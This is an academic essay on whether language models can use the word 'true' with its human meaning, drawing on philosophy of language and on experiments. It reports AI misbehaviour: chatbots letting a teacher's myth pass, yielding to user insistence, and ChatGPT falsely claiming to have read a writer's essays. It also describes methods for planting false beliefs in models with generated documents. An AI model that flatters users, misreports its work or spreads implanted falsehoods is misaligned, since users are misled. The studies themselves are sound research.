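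Rorty's earlier view can appeal only to cooperation, but Knowles thinks this appeal is stronger than Price allows. People drop many disagreements that aren't worth the trouble. When they do argue about things that make no practical difference, a reformer like Rorty can say that they ought to stop. But this is a proposal to change what people do, and Knowles judges that Price's account describes what they do now better than the early Rorty's does.

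Knowles's own objection to Price builds on one by Paul Showler about what would happen if people came to believe Price's explanation. Price holds that people argue because they naturally tend to find fault with contrary opinions. Someone who already suspected that there are no truths about ethics or politics might stop arguing about them after learning this. Price anticipated a version of this worry and replied that learning why we care about truth could no more make us stop caring than learning why we care about food or sex could. He added that even if people could stop, this would be a reason to keep the theory quiet, not to think it false. Showler doubts the first reply because people already let some disagreements go and might learn to let many more go.

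Price might make the norm more secure by explaining what it is good for, but Knowles sees a dilemma. One possible explanation is that the norm's function is social. Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, for example, hold that people argue primarily to persuade others. This explanation seems to undermine the practice, because people distinguish being rationally convinced from being talked or bullied into something, as Cesare Cozzo pointed out in another criticism of Price. The other possible explanation is that the norm helps people find out about their surroundings. They would then have good reason to keep it, but some claims would answer to the world in a way that others, perhaps including ethical ones, do not, a division that Price rejects in his wider philosophy.

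This dilemma threatens Price's attempt to combine the truth norm with that wider philosophy. It is much weaker evidence that people lack the norm, which Knowles doesn't claim. For the question of what "true" means in a model's output, the description of human practice matters more than the explanation of how it arose. Someone who thinks the norm exists because it helps people track the facts can use Price's contrast with the Mo'ans just as well.

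### What would show that a model has the truth norm

If people do use "true" with this norm, a model that uses the word as they do should behave differently from a Mo'an. Three differences are especially informative: how the model treats disagreement, what makes it change its answer, and what it does with a claim that turns out to be false.

A model with the truth norm treats a disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong. If one witness says a gate was shut and another says it was open at the same moment, a Mo'an could report both opinions, note that both witnesses had good grounds, and stop. It could even add that the two reports can't both be true, since that requires only logic and the schema. A speaker with the norm would try to resolve the conflict, and might ask where each witness was standing or whether there is a photograph, but would let a disagreement about ice cream go. The norm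 also applies when the model is a party to the disagreement. The chatbots in Richter and colleagues' study often let a teacher's myth pass, although they rejected most myths when asked directly. A Mo'an would do much the same, but so would a person who knew better and was being polite or wanted to get on with the teacher's request.

A model with the norm should also yield to reasons and not to insistence. If it has said that the gate was shut and the user replies "no, it was open" three times, the third reply gives it no more evidence than the first, whereas a photograph would. A model that gave way to both would be treating disagreement as something to end by any means, and one that gave way to neither would be exempting itself from a norm it should share with the user. Testing this takes care because an objection can itself be evidence, and a user who was standing at the gate deserves more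 weight than one who is guessing. A fair test would therefore hold constant what the user is in a position to know and vary only how often or how forcefully the user objects. It would also include cases in which the model was right at first and cases in which it was wrong, since a model that always changes its answer will seem open to correction whenever its first answer was wrong. Experiments on sycophancy measure this kind of behaviour.

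Finally, a model with the truth norm withdraws a well-grounded claim that proves false. Suppose the model reads a careful witness's statement, says that the gate was shut, and then receives a photograph showing it open. The justification norm requires it to change its opinion. But a Mo'an could do that and see nothing wrong with the earlier assertion, which was sincere and had adequate grounds at the time. A speaker with the truth norm would say that the earlier claim was wrong, but could add that it was reasonable to make. After a lucky guess, the same speaker would say that the claim was true but that the guesser lacked the grounds to make it. A model that could tell these cases apart in unfamiliar examples would be doing more than producing the apologies common in its training text. It would also have to reconsider what it had inferred from the withdrawn claim, such as that the dog must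 have got out through the hedge because the gate was shut.

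## What can be learned about truth from text alone

A base model learns to predict text from a record of people asserting things, disagreeing and taking things back, but nobody argues with the model itself during this training. Whether a learner could pick up the word "true" from such a record depends partly on whether it could learn any word that way. The best-known argument that it couldn't is a thought experiment about an octopus.

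### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. When someone says "open the window", the words have a meaning that stays constant across uses, and the speaker also has an intention about a particular window. Bender and Koller don't commit to a theory of this constant meaning, but they require it to have an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. A system that learns only to predict strings receives only form, so they conclude that it can't learn how form relates to the world, however much text it gets.

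In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what sticks are. Bender and Koller gave much the same request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

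Suppose B also used to say "that's true" and "that's false". The octopus could learn a good deal about these phrases, such as that A and B seldom rely on a claim after B has called it false, and that "everything you told me yesterday was true" tends to go with B repeating what A said yesterday. But if A says that the rope has snapped, the octopus can't look at the rope to check. So if the octopus argument works against "true", it does so only because it works against words like "rope". The same is true of the argument of Floridi and colleagues.

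Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, doubts that the bear example shows even this. Most people know what a stick is and still couldn't give good advice about fighting a bear. If the octopus had also listened to two islanders who talk only about driving off bears with sticks, it could give excellent advice without ever having seen a stick. The original octopus lacked conversation on the right topic. Bender and Koller consider whether more text would help, and answer that people always have new things to say about a changing world, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many exchanges. But this assumes that the octopus could only memorise exchanges, and one that worked out general patterns would need far fewer.

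If an octopus that gave flawless advice would still not understand, the dispute is about what meaning is rather than what systems trained on text can do. Gubelmann traces the dispute to the assumption that meaning is a mapping from words to things, and holds instead that meaning consists in the norms that make uses of words correct or incorrect. This account suits "true" rather well, since there is no object for the word to map onto. But it also creates a difficulty, because reading about people who hold each other to a norm doesn't make the reader subject to it.

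Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *Philosophy of understanding*, knew of no definitive reason why language models could never understand language, but thought it far from obvious that they could. But part of the dispute concerns programming languages, which are precise enough for researchers to prove things about them.

### What a learner could get from honest assertions

Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any record of what the programs output. They argue that it couldn't learn to run a program. Some of that code consists of unit tests, with lines asserting, for instance, that the square of 3 equals 9. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get something from these lines, but reply that somebody would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests, which would give it more than form.

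In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a perfect learner could learn from assertions that two expressions in a program have the same value. The learner can query an "assertion oracle" by naming two expressions and a context, meaning the rest of the program around them. The oracle always answers correctly whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The learner uses the answers to build a representation of each expression. It succeeds if these representations are enough to determine, without further queries, whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context.

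The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Merrill and colleagues call such a language strongly transparent. Sums of whole numbers are an example, because "2+6" is 8 in any of them. Their proof supplies a method:

1. List all possible strings in a fixed order, starting with the shortest.
2. Go down the list, asking the oracle about each string, until one has the same value as the expression.
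3. Use that string's position in the list as the expression's representation.

The search must end, because the expression itself is on the list. The searches for "2+6" and "5+3" stop at the same string, so the two sums get the same representation. Expressions with different values get different representations.

The method can fail when the value of an expression depends on its context, as it does with variables in a program or pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues prove that for some such languages, every method fails. Their example is a family of programming languages that differ only in a secret number M, which may be infinite. Each program checks whether a particular number n is less than M. The learner has to represent this check and the word "True" in a way that shows which programs give them the same value.

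Suppose M is infinite, so that the check always comes out True. The learner can ask only finitely many questions before it settles on its representations. If the largest n it asks about is 1,000, every answer is "same value". The answers would have been the same if M had been 1,001, so the learner would have built the same representations. But the two languages differ on every program in which n is 1,001 or more, so the learner must be wrong about one of them.

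This probably doesn't count against text in particular. A programmer who could run the programs but didn't know M would face the same problem, because they would find out about only one value of n at a time. Finite evidence of any kind can't settle a claim about infinitely many cases. Merrill and colleagues also point out that their standard allows no mistakes, and that if n had an upper limit, the learner could find M with only a few questions by repeatedly halving the range. They make no strong claims about English, though they expect it to be harder than code, since what a word like "that" refers to can depend on surroundings that the text doesn't describe.

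Even a successful learner gets only part of what it needs for truth. The oracle reports whether two values are the same. If someone swapped the values True and False throughout a language, the oracle's answers would stay the same. A learner could sort all the sentences into two groups, like Dummett's learner sorting the final positions of a game, and still not know which group speakers aim for. Actual text provides a clue, because people mostly assert sentences from one of the groups. Programmers write assertions they expect to pass, and Merrill and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect a similar bias towards truth in ordinary speech. But ordinary text also contains many false sentences, and nobody has separated them from the true ones.

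### How the distinction can arise without labels

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes one way a model could learn to separate true statements from false ones. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues propose the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis", which holds that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the claim about the moon landing as false can therefore predict the next claim better, and training favours better prediction.

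Researchers built an artificial language to test whether such clustering is enough. Every example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise, both are random. Nothing in the example indicates which kind it is.

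Consider a model that has memorised the correct attributes and has to predict the last token. If it has noticed that the earlier attribute was correct, it can be certain of this one, and its penalty is zero. If it has noticed that the earlier attribute was wrong, the best it can do is to give all the possible attributes an equal chance. A model that ignores the earlier pair has to hedge. It gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the remaining 1 − ρ over all the attributes. Compared with the model that noticed, it pays an extra −log₂ ρ on true examples and an extra −log₂(1 − ρ) on false ones. The unit is the bit, which is the penalty for giving the right token a probability of one half. When there are many attributes, a model that keeps track of one hidden yes-or-no variable, whether the example is a true one, therefore saves on average

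H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

If half of the examples are true, the average saving is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the largest possible. If 99 per cent are true, it is only 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.081 bits, because false examples are rare. On each false example, though, the model that hedged gave the actual token only a hundredth of the probability it could have given.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on examples built from 512 subjects and 512 attributes. Of these examples, 99 per cent were true. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 examples, the model had memorised the correct attributes. It then predicted them with near certainty even after a wrong attribute, when that prediction was likely to be wrong. A simple classifier could separate true from false examples by the model's activations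 only after about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model's predictions after a wrong attribute became less certain. The separation came later still when 99.9 per cent of the examples were true, and it never appeared when all of them were.

The model has to memorise which attribute goes with each subject before it can separate true from false, because it detects a false pair by comparing it with what it has memorised. In the simplified version that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed mathematically, the network adds the contributions of the subject and the attribute. Training makes these largely cancel out when the attribute is the memorised one. The network then rescales the total to a standard length. If the contributions cancel, little remains besides the prediction for the next attribute, so rescaling magnifies that prediction and makes the model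 more confident. If the attribute doesn't match, what remains of the contributions takes up most of the length and the prediction stays weak.

They found the same order of events when they trained small transformers on English sentences, again pairing true with true and false with false. They also tested Llama-3-8B, which Meta had trained on ordinary text, by having it complete sentences about which language somebody speaks. The probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of about 4.55 when two false sentences came first instead of true ones. They then added the average difference between the model's activations on true and false sentences to its activations. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences, so the separation affects the model's output, at least for sentences of this kind.

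The hypothesis predicts the drop in probability, but there is another possible explanation. Language models are good at continuing any pattern in their input, including a run of wrong answers. Llama might have continued the run just as readily if falsehoods had been scattered at random through its training text.

### Reliable facts or reliable speakers

Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed a related explanation, the persona hypothesis, in 2024. In their view, a model learns to imitate the different kinds of speaker in its training text, some truthful and some not, and infers from the wording of a text which kind wrote it. An encyclopaedic style, for example, suggests a more careful writer than a casual post does.

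On both hypotheses, a model can predict text better by estimating how reliable it is, but the evidence for that estimate differs. Joshi and colleagues assume that true and false statements are worded differently. The artificial language has no such differences in style, so the model can only check each example against the facts it has memorised. A model that relied on style would treat a falsehood in a well-written forgery as true. Memorised facts would expose the falsehood, but they wouldn't help with a subject that was missing from the training data. Real models could easily use both kinds of evidence.

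Neither hypothesis yet explains the use of the word "true". The artificial language doesn't contain the word, and a model could track the hidden variable without connecting it to anything people say. Ordinary text could supply that connection. People write "that's a myth" after some statements more than others, so a model that already registers which statements don't fit can more easily predict where "myth" and "false" will appear. Its use of "false" would then depend on more than the neighbouring words, though perhaps not on whether the statement is false.

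### Frequent is not the same as true

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the "correct" attribute in the artificial language is just the one that appears most often with its subject. If they had declared Rome the capital of France and put it in 99 per cent of the examples, the model would have treated "Paris" as the mismatch. This explains how a model could learn to separate common claims in its training text from rare ones. For most simple facts, that is close enough to separating true from false, but it may not be for the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains.

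The errors are also unusually easy to detect because they are random. Popular myths are not random, and Krestnikov's small models lost most or all of their preference for right answers when the errors followed a consistent rule. Co-occurrence could still help a model reject a popular myth, but only indirectly. If people who repeat the brain myth also tend to be wrong about other things, and people who deny it tend to be right about them, a model could give the denials more weight even where they are in the minority. The artificial language doesn't test this, because each subject in it has one dominant attribute and no consistent alternative.

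There is some evidence that large models learn more than how common a property is. People distinguish "airplanes have wings", which is true because of what airplanes are, from "airplanes have passengers", which merely happens to be true of most of them. Grammar doesn't mark the difference, and some psychologists have argued that nobody could learn it from associations between words. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2024) compared human ratings of 208 such statements with the judgements of eight language models. The judgements of the six oldest models reflected how common a property is, but showed little trace of the distinction once Hu and colleagues controlled for this. GPT-3.5 barely drew the distinction, while GPT-4 drew it clearly.

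The comparison isn't a clean test of learning from text alone, because GPT-4 had also had post-training. Hu and colleagues also asked the two newest models for ratings directly, whereas for the older ones they measured how close the model's representations of "airplanes" and "have wings" were. The distinction they tested was between two kinds of truth, not between truths and popular falsehoods. Still, researchers had thought that no learner that works by association could make this distinction, and a model trained mostly on text did.

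### Whether falsehoods really cluster

Ravfogel and colleagues support the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is a claim about ordinary text, with a corpus called MAVEN-FACT. Annotators judged whether each event mentioned in its articles happened. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite verdict, about 2.1 per cent were negative. If the negative verdicts fell at random, two mentions from the same article would both be negative about 0.044 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 0.09 per cent, roughly double. Ravfogel and colleagues take this to show that false assertions cluster in the same articles.

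But a negative label in this corpus means that, according to the text, an event certainly did not happen, not that anyone asserted something false. Li, Peng and colleagues, who built the corpus and describe it in *MAVEN-Fact* (2024), told annotators to go by the text alone and ignore anything else they knew. In one of their examples, a driver braked but "was unable to stop in time". The stopping gets the negative label, though the sentence may be true. An honest article about a cancelled festival would contain many such events, so it could get more negative labels than an article full of lies, which might get none.

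The labelling may itself have produced some of the clustering. One rule Li and colleagues gave the annotators was that if an event did not happen, the events marked as its preconditions did not happen either. Labelling one event as not having happened could therefore lead to the same label for others in the same article. *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) also took the 4,480 underlying documents from Wikipedia, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news stories. Wikipedia is an unlikely place to find clusters of false assertions.

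The figures show that events that didn't happen tend to appear together. The hypothesis could still be right, and the example of the moon landing and the flat Earth is plausible enough. To test it, researchers would need a large body of ordinary text whose assertions someone had checked against outside evidence.

### Teaching a model something false

If models learn from text which claims to treat as true, changing the text should change what they treat as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F (the real figure is about 350 °F). For each claim, they had a language model write a detailed description of a world where the claim is true, and then tens of thousands of documents that take that world for granted, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They trained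 a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The training penalized prediction errors in the same way as pretraining, although this Llama had already been through post-training.

A model might repeat the claim about cakes without applying it elsewhere, so Slocum and colleagues also tested it on related tasks. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. For most claims, the model's answers fitted the false version. A model that had only received the claim in its prompt also did well on these tasks. The two models differed when Slocum and colleagues challenged the claim. They told each model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and they had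 another model argue against the claim for four turns. The model trained on documents usually kept to the claim and sometimes tried to persuade the other model, whereas the prompted model often gave it up.

Longer reasoning didn't help either. In one case, a different model trained on the cake documents produced reasoning that mentioned the common advice of 350 °F and compared both temperatures, but its final answer was 450 °F. This is a sensible way to weigh conflicting sources, but it led to the wrong answer because the researchers had forged so many of them.

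The method worked much less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it actually weakens with the square of distance) would use the cube law to solve physics problems. When asked to find the errors in a passage that stated the law, the same model correctly identified it as false. A competent user of "true" judges a claim consistently and reasons in line with that judgment, but this model reasoned from a claim that it also called false. The likely reason is that little else the model had learned depends on the temperature of a cake, while a great deal depends on how gravity works, from orbits to tides. The new documents couldn't overwrite it all.

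Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the models, applying a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements to the implanted claims. The probe mostly classed the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, except for the most outlandish claims. In a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell false statements from true ones across many subjects. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

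Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that the model secretly knew the other claims were false. When they examined one such probe, they found it was responding to features connected with hypothetical scenarios and with how normal a text seems. The forged documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been responding to their odd tone.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept whatever claim appears in a marked field of its prompt. The training documents covered thousands of false claims, and each document followed a statement of the claim it took for granted. They then measured how often the model acted on new claims without mentioning that the claims came from the prompt. On simple questions the rate was 9 per cent before training, 65 per cent after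 training on 100 claims, and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The model had evidently learned something general about which source to trust, which both the co-occurrence and persona hypotheses require. Its acceptance was shallower than that of a model trained on documents about one particular claim, and it gave up the claims more easily when the user objected.

One measurement used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of a network into the words those activations favour. When the original model processed an answer built on a false claim, words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared more strongly than when its prompt contained no such claim. In the trained model, a false claim in the marked field produced no more of these words than a true one. So the original model associated claims that contradicted what it had learned with words for falsehood,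 and the training removed this association for claims from the trusted source. The original model was not a base model, so its earlier post-training may have helped to create the association.

Training a model on a false claim can also affect its judgments about unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the "Ondari River". Models trained on documents about one particular false claim became worse at telling the difference, even though the claims had nothing to do with rivers. The model trained on thousands of claims, each with its source marked, kept most of this ability. Perhaps learning false claims with no sign of their source makes a model more likely to accept other made-up things, and being able to attribute each claim to a source helps prevent this.

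When a model trained on forged cookbooks says it is true that bakers use 450 °F, it has either made a mistake or used "true" to mean something like agreement with its training documents. Its answers in these experiments would be the same either way. A person who grew up with the same cookbooks would also say the claim was true. That person would clearly be mistaken, because they learned the word from people who use it for more than agreement with cookbooks, and because they would withdraw the claim after a few of their cakes burned.

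## Inheriting the meaning of "true" from human speakers

A language model learned the word "true" from human writing. If a word can keep its meaning as it passes from one user to another, the model's "true" may mean the same as ours, even if the model applies it badly. Philosophers have studied this kind of inheritance since the 1970s, mostly using names as examples, and several have recently extended this work to language models.

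### Meaning more than one knows

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke argued that what a name refers to depends on the name's history, not on who fits the speaker's beliefs. Someone may know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, which is equally true of Murray Gell-Mann, but when they say "Feynman" they are still talking about Feynman. This is because Feynman's parents gave him the name, their friends picked it up, and a chain of speakers passed it along to this person, who may have forgotten where they heard it.

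Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words that stand for kinds of thing. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "that's a beech", they have said something false, so "beech" must mean beeches even when they use it. Putnam explained this by their reliance on experts. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves just like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for.

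Tyler Burge's best-known example, from 1979, is a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, but tells a doctor that it has spread to the thigh. The patient accepts the doctor's explanation that arthritis affects only joints. Burge held that the patient was wrong about arthritis, rather than right about some other condition that they called "arthritis". In a community that also used the word for pains in the thigh, the same patient could have said the same thing and been right. Philosophers call this reliance on other speakers deference. Externalism is the wider view that what a speaker's words mean depends partly on their surroundings and on other people. Burge also applied his argument to words like "contract", which don't name a substance whose chemistry experts could discover.

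### Training text has a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two occurrences of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the first, ants crossing some sand happen to leave a trail in the shape of those words, but they haven't said anything about anyone. In the second, a logic student called Luke texts the words to a friend. The only sentence Luke has read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano wrongly credited him with this proof, which was Kurt Gödel's. Luke's only real belief about Peano therefore fits Gödel instead, but Luke has still said something false about Peano.

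Luke knows nothing about Peano, so knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the name's history explains it. Luke got the name from a writer who got it from others, and so on back to Peano. A language model trained on the same sentence got the name from the same source. The objection that models receive only the shapes of words therefore leaves out the histories of use that come with those shapes, and a history can determine what a word refers to even if the user knows nothing about it.

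This is compatible with much of the octopus argument. Bender and Koller may be right that the octopus can't learn what "coconut" means, but the word in its messages could still refer to coconuts.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. Reference requires the right kind of history, which they think depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers. Models converse in ordinary ways, which makes them look more like Luke than like the ants, but this is only initial evidence. To show that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, they imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. The example seems right about isolation but doesn't help much with membership, because Izzy is human and wants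 something from the people at the other end. In a preprint of the article, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) add that a model may belong to many communities at once, which could leave some of its words without a definite reference. They note that the same happens to people on a smaller scale.

### Meaning at second hand

A model's words might have meaning even if the model isn't a speaker. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that models resemble libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the copier by accident, because the copy's meaning derives from the original.

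Models write new sentences, though, so copying can't be the whole explanation. A program that prints words picked at random from a library is copying words that somebody meant. But if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because only chance put the words together. They propose that a new sentence has derived meaning if the process that assembles it is sensitive to whether the source text was intelligible, meaning that someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. Language models seem to pass a rough test for this, since they nearly always produce intelligible text but would produce gibberish if developers trained them on it.

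A model can be sensitive to whether a sentence is intelligible without being sensitive to whether it is true. For example, "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is intelligible. On this account, a model that prints "it is true that Shakespeare was born in 2023" has produced a meaningful but false sentence.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a difficulty for the comparison with libraries. They asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and list some facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died on the scaffold in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training text had called him that, so GPT-4 can't have copied the reference from there. In a harder version of the task, the model draws a new picture out of keyboard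 characters and names its parts, which nobody could have mentioned before.

Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each group of people whose intentions might give the names a model uses their reference. The people who rate answers in post-training probably aren't the source, because a model without that training could plausibly do the same task. The makers don't seem to be the source either. If one team built a model as a chatbot and another built an identical one to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred. The user's intentions aren't essential, since a random process might have produced the prompt. Readers are the most promising candidate, but they can also find meaning in marks that the wind leaves in sand.

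The difficulty would disappear if models had intentions. Lederman and Mahowald point out that some philosophers, called interpretationists, would readily accept that models do. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if assuming so explains its behaviour well, whether or not it is conscious. The difficulty does not arise for the word "true", which is old and constantly used in training text, but it would arise for a new label that a model invented for true statements.

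### Training in place of an intention

Kripke added a condition to the historical account, that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. This condition seems to exclude models. Kripke added it because someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark got the name from other people but isn't talking about the emperor.

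Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no intentions and argues that pretraining does for them what an intention to conform does for people. People need that intention when they first pick up a name, because something has to tie their future uses to past ones. Once they have learned the name, they use it without thinking about how others use it, and it is enough that they don't decide to use it differently. Koch argues that pretraining ties a model's uses to past ones because developers design the model to go on using words as the training text uses them. The aardvark case can't arise, since a model without intentions can't decide to depart from common usage.

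*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that Koch misdescribes training, which it says uses internet posts merely as data about which words tend to follow which. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and Ayer isn't using "and" as they did, and what the books mean doesn't affect the count. But counting produces only a number, whereas training on the books produces a system that goes on using "and" much as their authors did. That continued use is at least a large part of the continuity Koch needs.

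The article itself proposes that a chatbot's sentences are true or false because its designers built it to produce true ones, just as a thermostat's display can be true because its makers designed it to show the temperature. This proposal faces the problem of the two teams with identical models. It also seems to imply that if a company built a chatbot purely to please its users, nothing the chatbot produced would be false, which is hard to believe when the chatbot flatters them.

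### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree with externalists that Luke can refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him. They deny that this helps models:

1. What words literally mean on a particular occasion depends on the intentions of whoever produces them.
2. Borrowing a meaning from other speakers also takes an intention, which is to use the word as they do.
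3. Language models have no such intentions.
4. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning, either of their own or by deference.

To support the claim that meaning depends on intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a speaker, Sita, who mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". They expect most people to judge that what she said is false, even though her listeners can see what the object is and would naturally take her to mean the sports equipment. They then extend the point from ambiguous words to all words. Any sequence of sounds could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to settle which conventions apply. The intention needn't be conscious. Sita has it if a thought about the animal led her to say "bat".

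Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a word borrowed without an intention to defer gets either a new reference or none. This claim comes from Kripke's example of a speaker who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models lack even unconscious intentions of this kind. A model splits text into tokens that often aren't words, and it starts with the same numbers for "bat" whether the text is about caves or cricket. The same type of network can also learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its numbers as standing for language. And since developers train it to predict tokens, any intentions it had would be about tokens. They argue that its output seems meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker produced it. They call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn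 a great deal from it.

These reasons are the weakest part of the argument. A model starts with the same numbers for every "bat", but its later layers change them depending on the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of an earlier model, BERT, in which occurrences of an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. The point about predicting tokens looks like the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a cluster associated with words about animals is still not a concept of an animal. That may be so, but then they need an account of concepts that excludes such clusters, and facts about tokens won't provide one.

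Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but entirely different meanings. If its members happened to write the same texts as English speakers, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models aren't sensitive to meaning. But an externalist would expect the weights to be the same and the meanings to differ, just as people on Earth and Twin Earth could be alike inside and still refer to different liquids.

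### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, accept that chatbots may well lack the relevant intentions but deny that meaning depends on them, even in people. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but, by a slip of the tongue, says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". The contestant has said something false and loses the point, despite never intending to use the word "rats". Or suppose a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for the doctor's child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then tests a patient, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the message.

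Stone and Stojnić hold that which word someone has used depends on the item their language system selected, together with that item's history, and not on their intentions. English has two words spelled "racket". One comes from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, through Latin and French, and the other began as an imitation of noise. A person who says "racket" has selected one or the other. Training has a similar effect on a model, because predicting the words around "racket" requires it to represent the word differently near "tennis" than near "din". Once a system has selected a word, the word's ordinary meaning comes with it. This also explains the example of the bat in the window, since Sita selected the word for the animal.

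On this view, a model doesn't have to take part in the conventions of a language as long as it conforms to them. A chess program doesn't intend to follow the rules, but its outputs are still moves in chess. Stone and Stojnić answer the puzzle about Marion Starlight with the case of a friend who is confused about French history and gives the same description while thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras. The friend's text would still be about Robespierre.

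Hattiangadi and Schoubye could object that slips make sense only against a background of intentional speech. The contestant usually means what they say, and other people's intentions sustain the conventions. This is plausible, but it supports only the premise that a language needs speakers with intentions, and the people who wrote the training text were such speakers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need the stronger premise that every meaningful sentence needs an intention behind it.

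Stone and Stojnić stress that it takes little for words to have this kind of meaning. They discuss a conversation in which ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of her essays when it hadn't retrieved them. We can call that sentence false only because it means what it would mean if a person had written it. It doesn't follow that ChatGPT asserted anything, or understood what reading is.

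### Whether "true" is like a name

These arguments are mostly about names, animals and liquids, and "true" is a different sort of word. Koch claims only that names and "paradigm terms" keep their reference through training. People can fix the reference of a paradigm term with a sample, as when they point to some water and decide that "water" means whatever is the same liquid. Nobody fixed the reference of "true" this way, but someone could. They would list some truths, such as that snow is white and that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, and say that "true" applies to everything with the same property.

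This would work badly because the propositions on the list have many properties in common. For example, people widely believe them and have good evidence for them, so the list doesn't settle which property the word picks out. A sample of water raises a similar problem, but there the underlying chemistry can settle it. Deflationists deny that truth has an underlying nature that could do the same. The comparison fails even if they are wrong. A liquid could pass every everyday test for water and turn out to be something else, just as fool's gold isn't gold. But if the gate was shut, the truth schema implies that the proposition that the gate was shut is true, so it can't turn out to be something that only resembles a truth.

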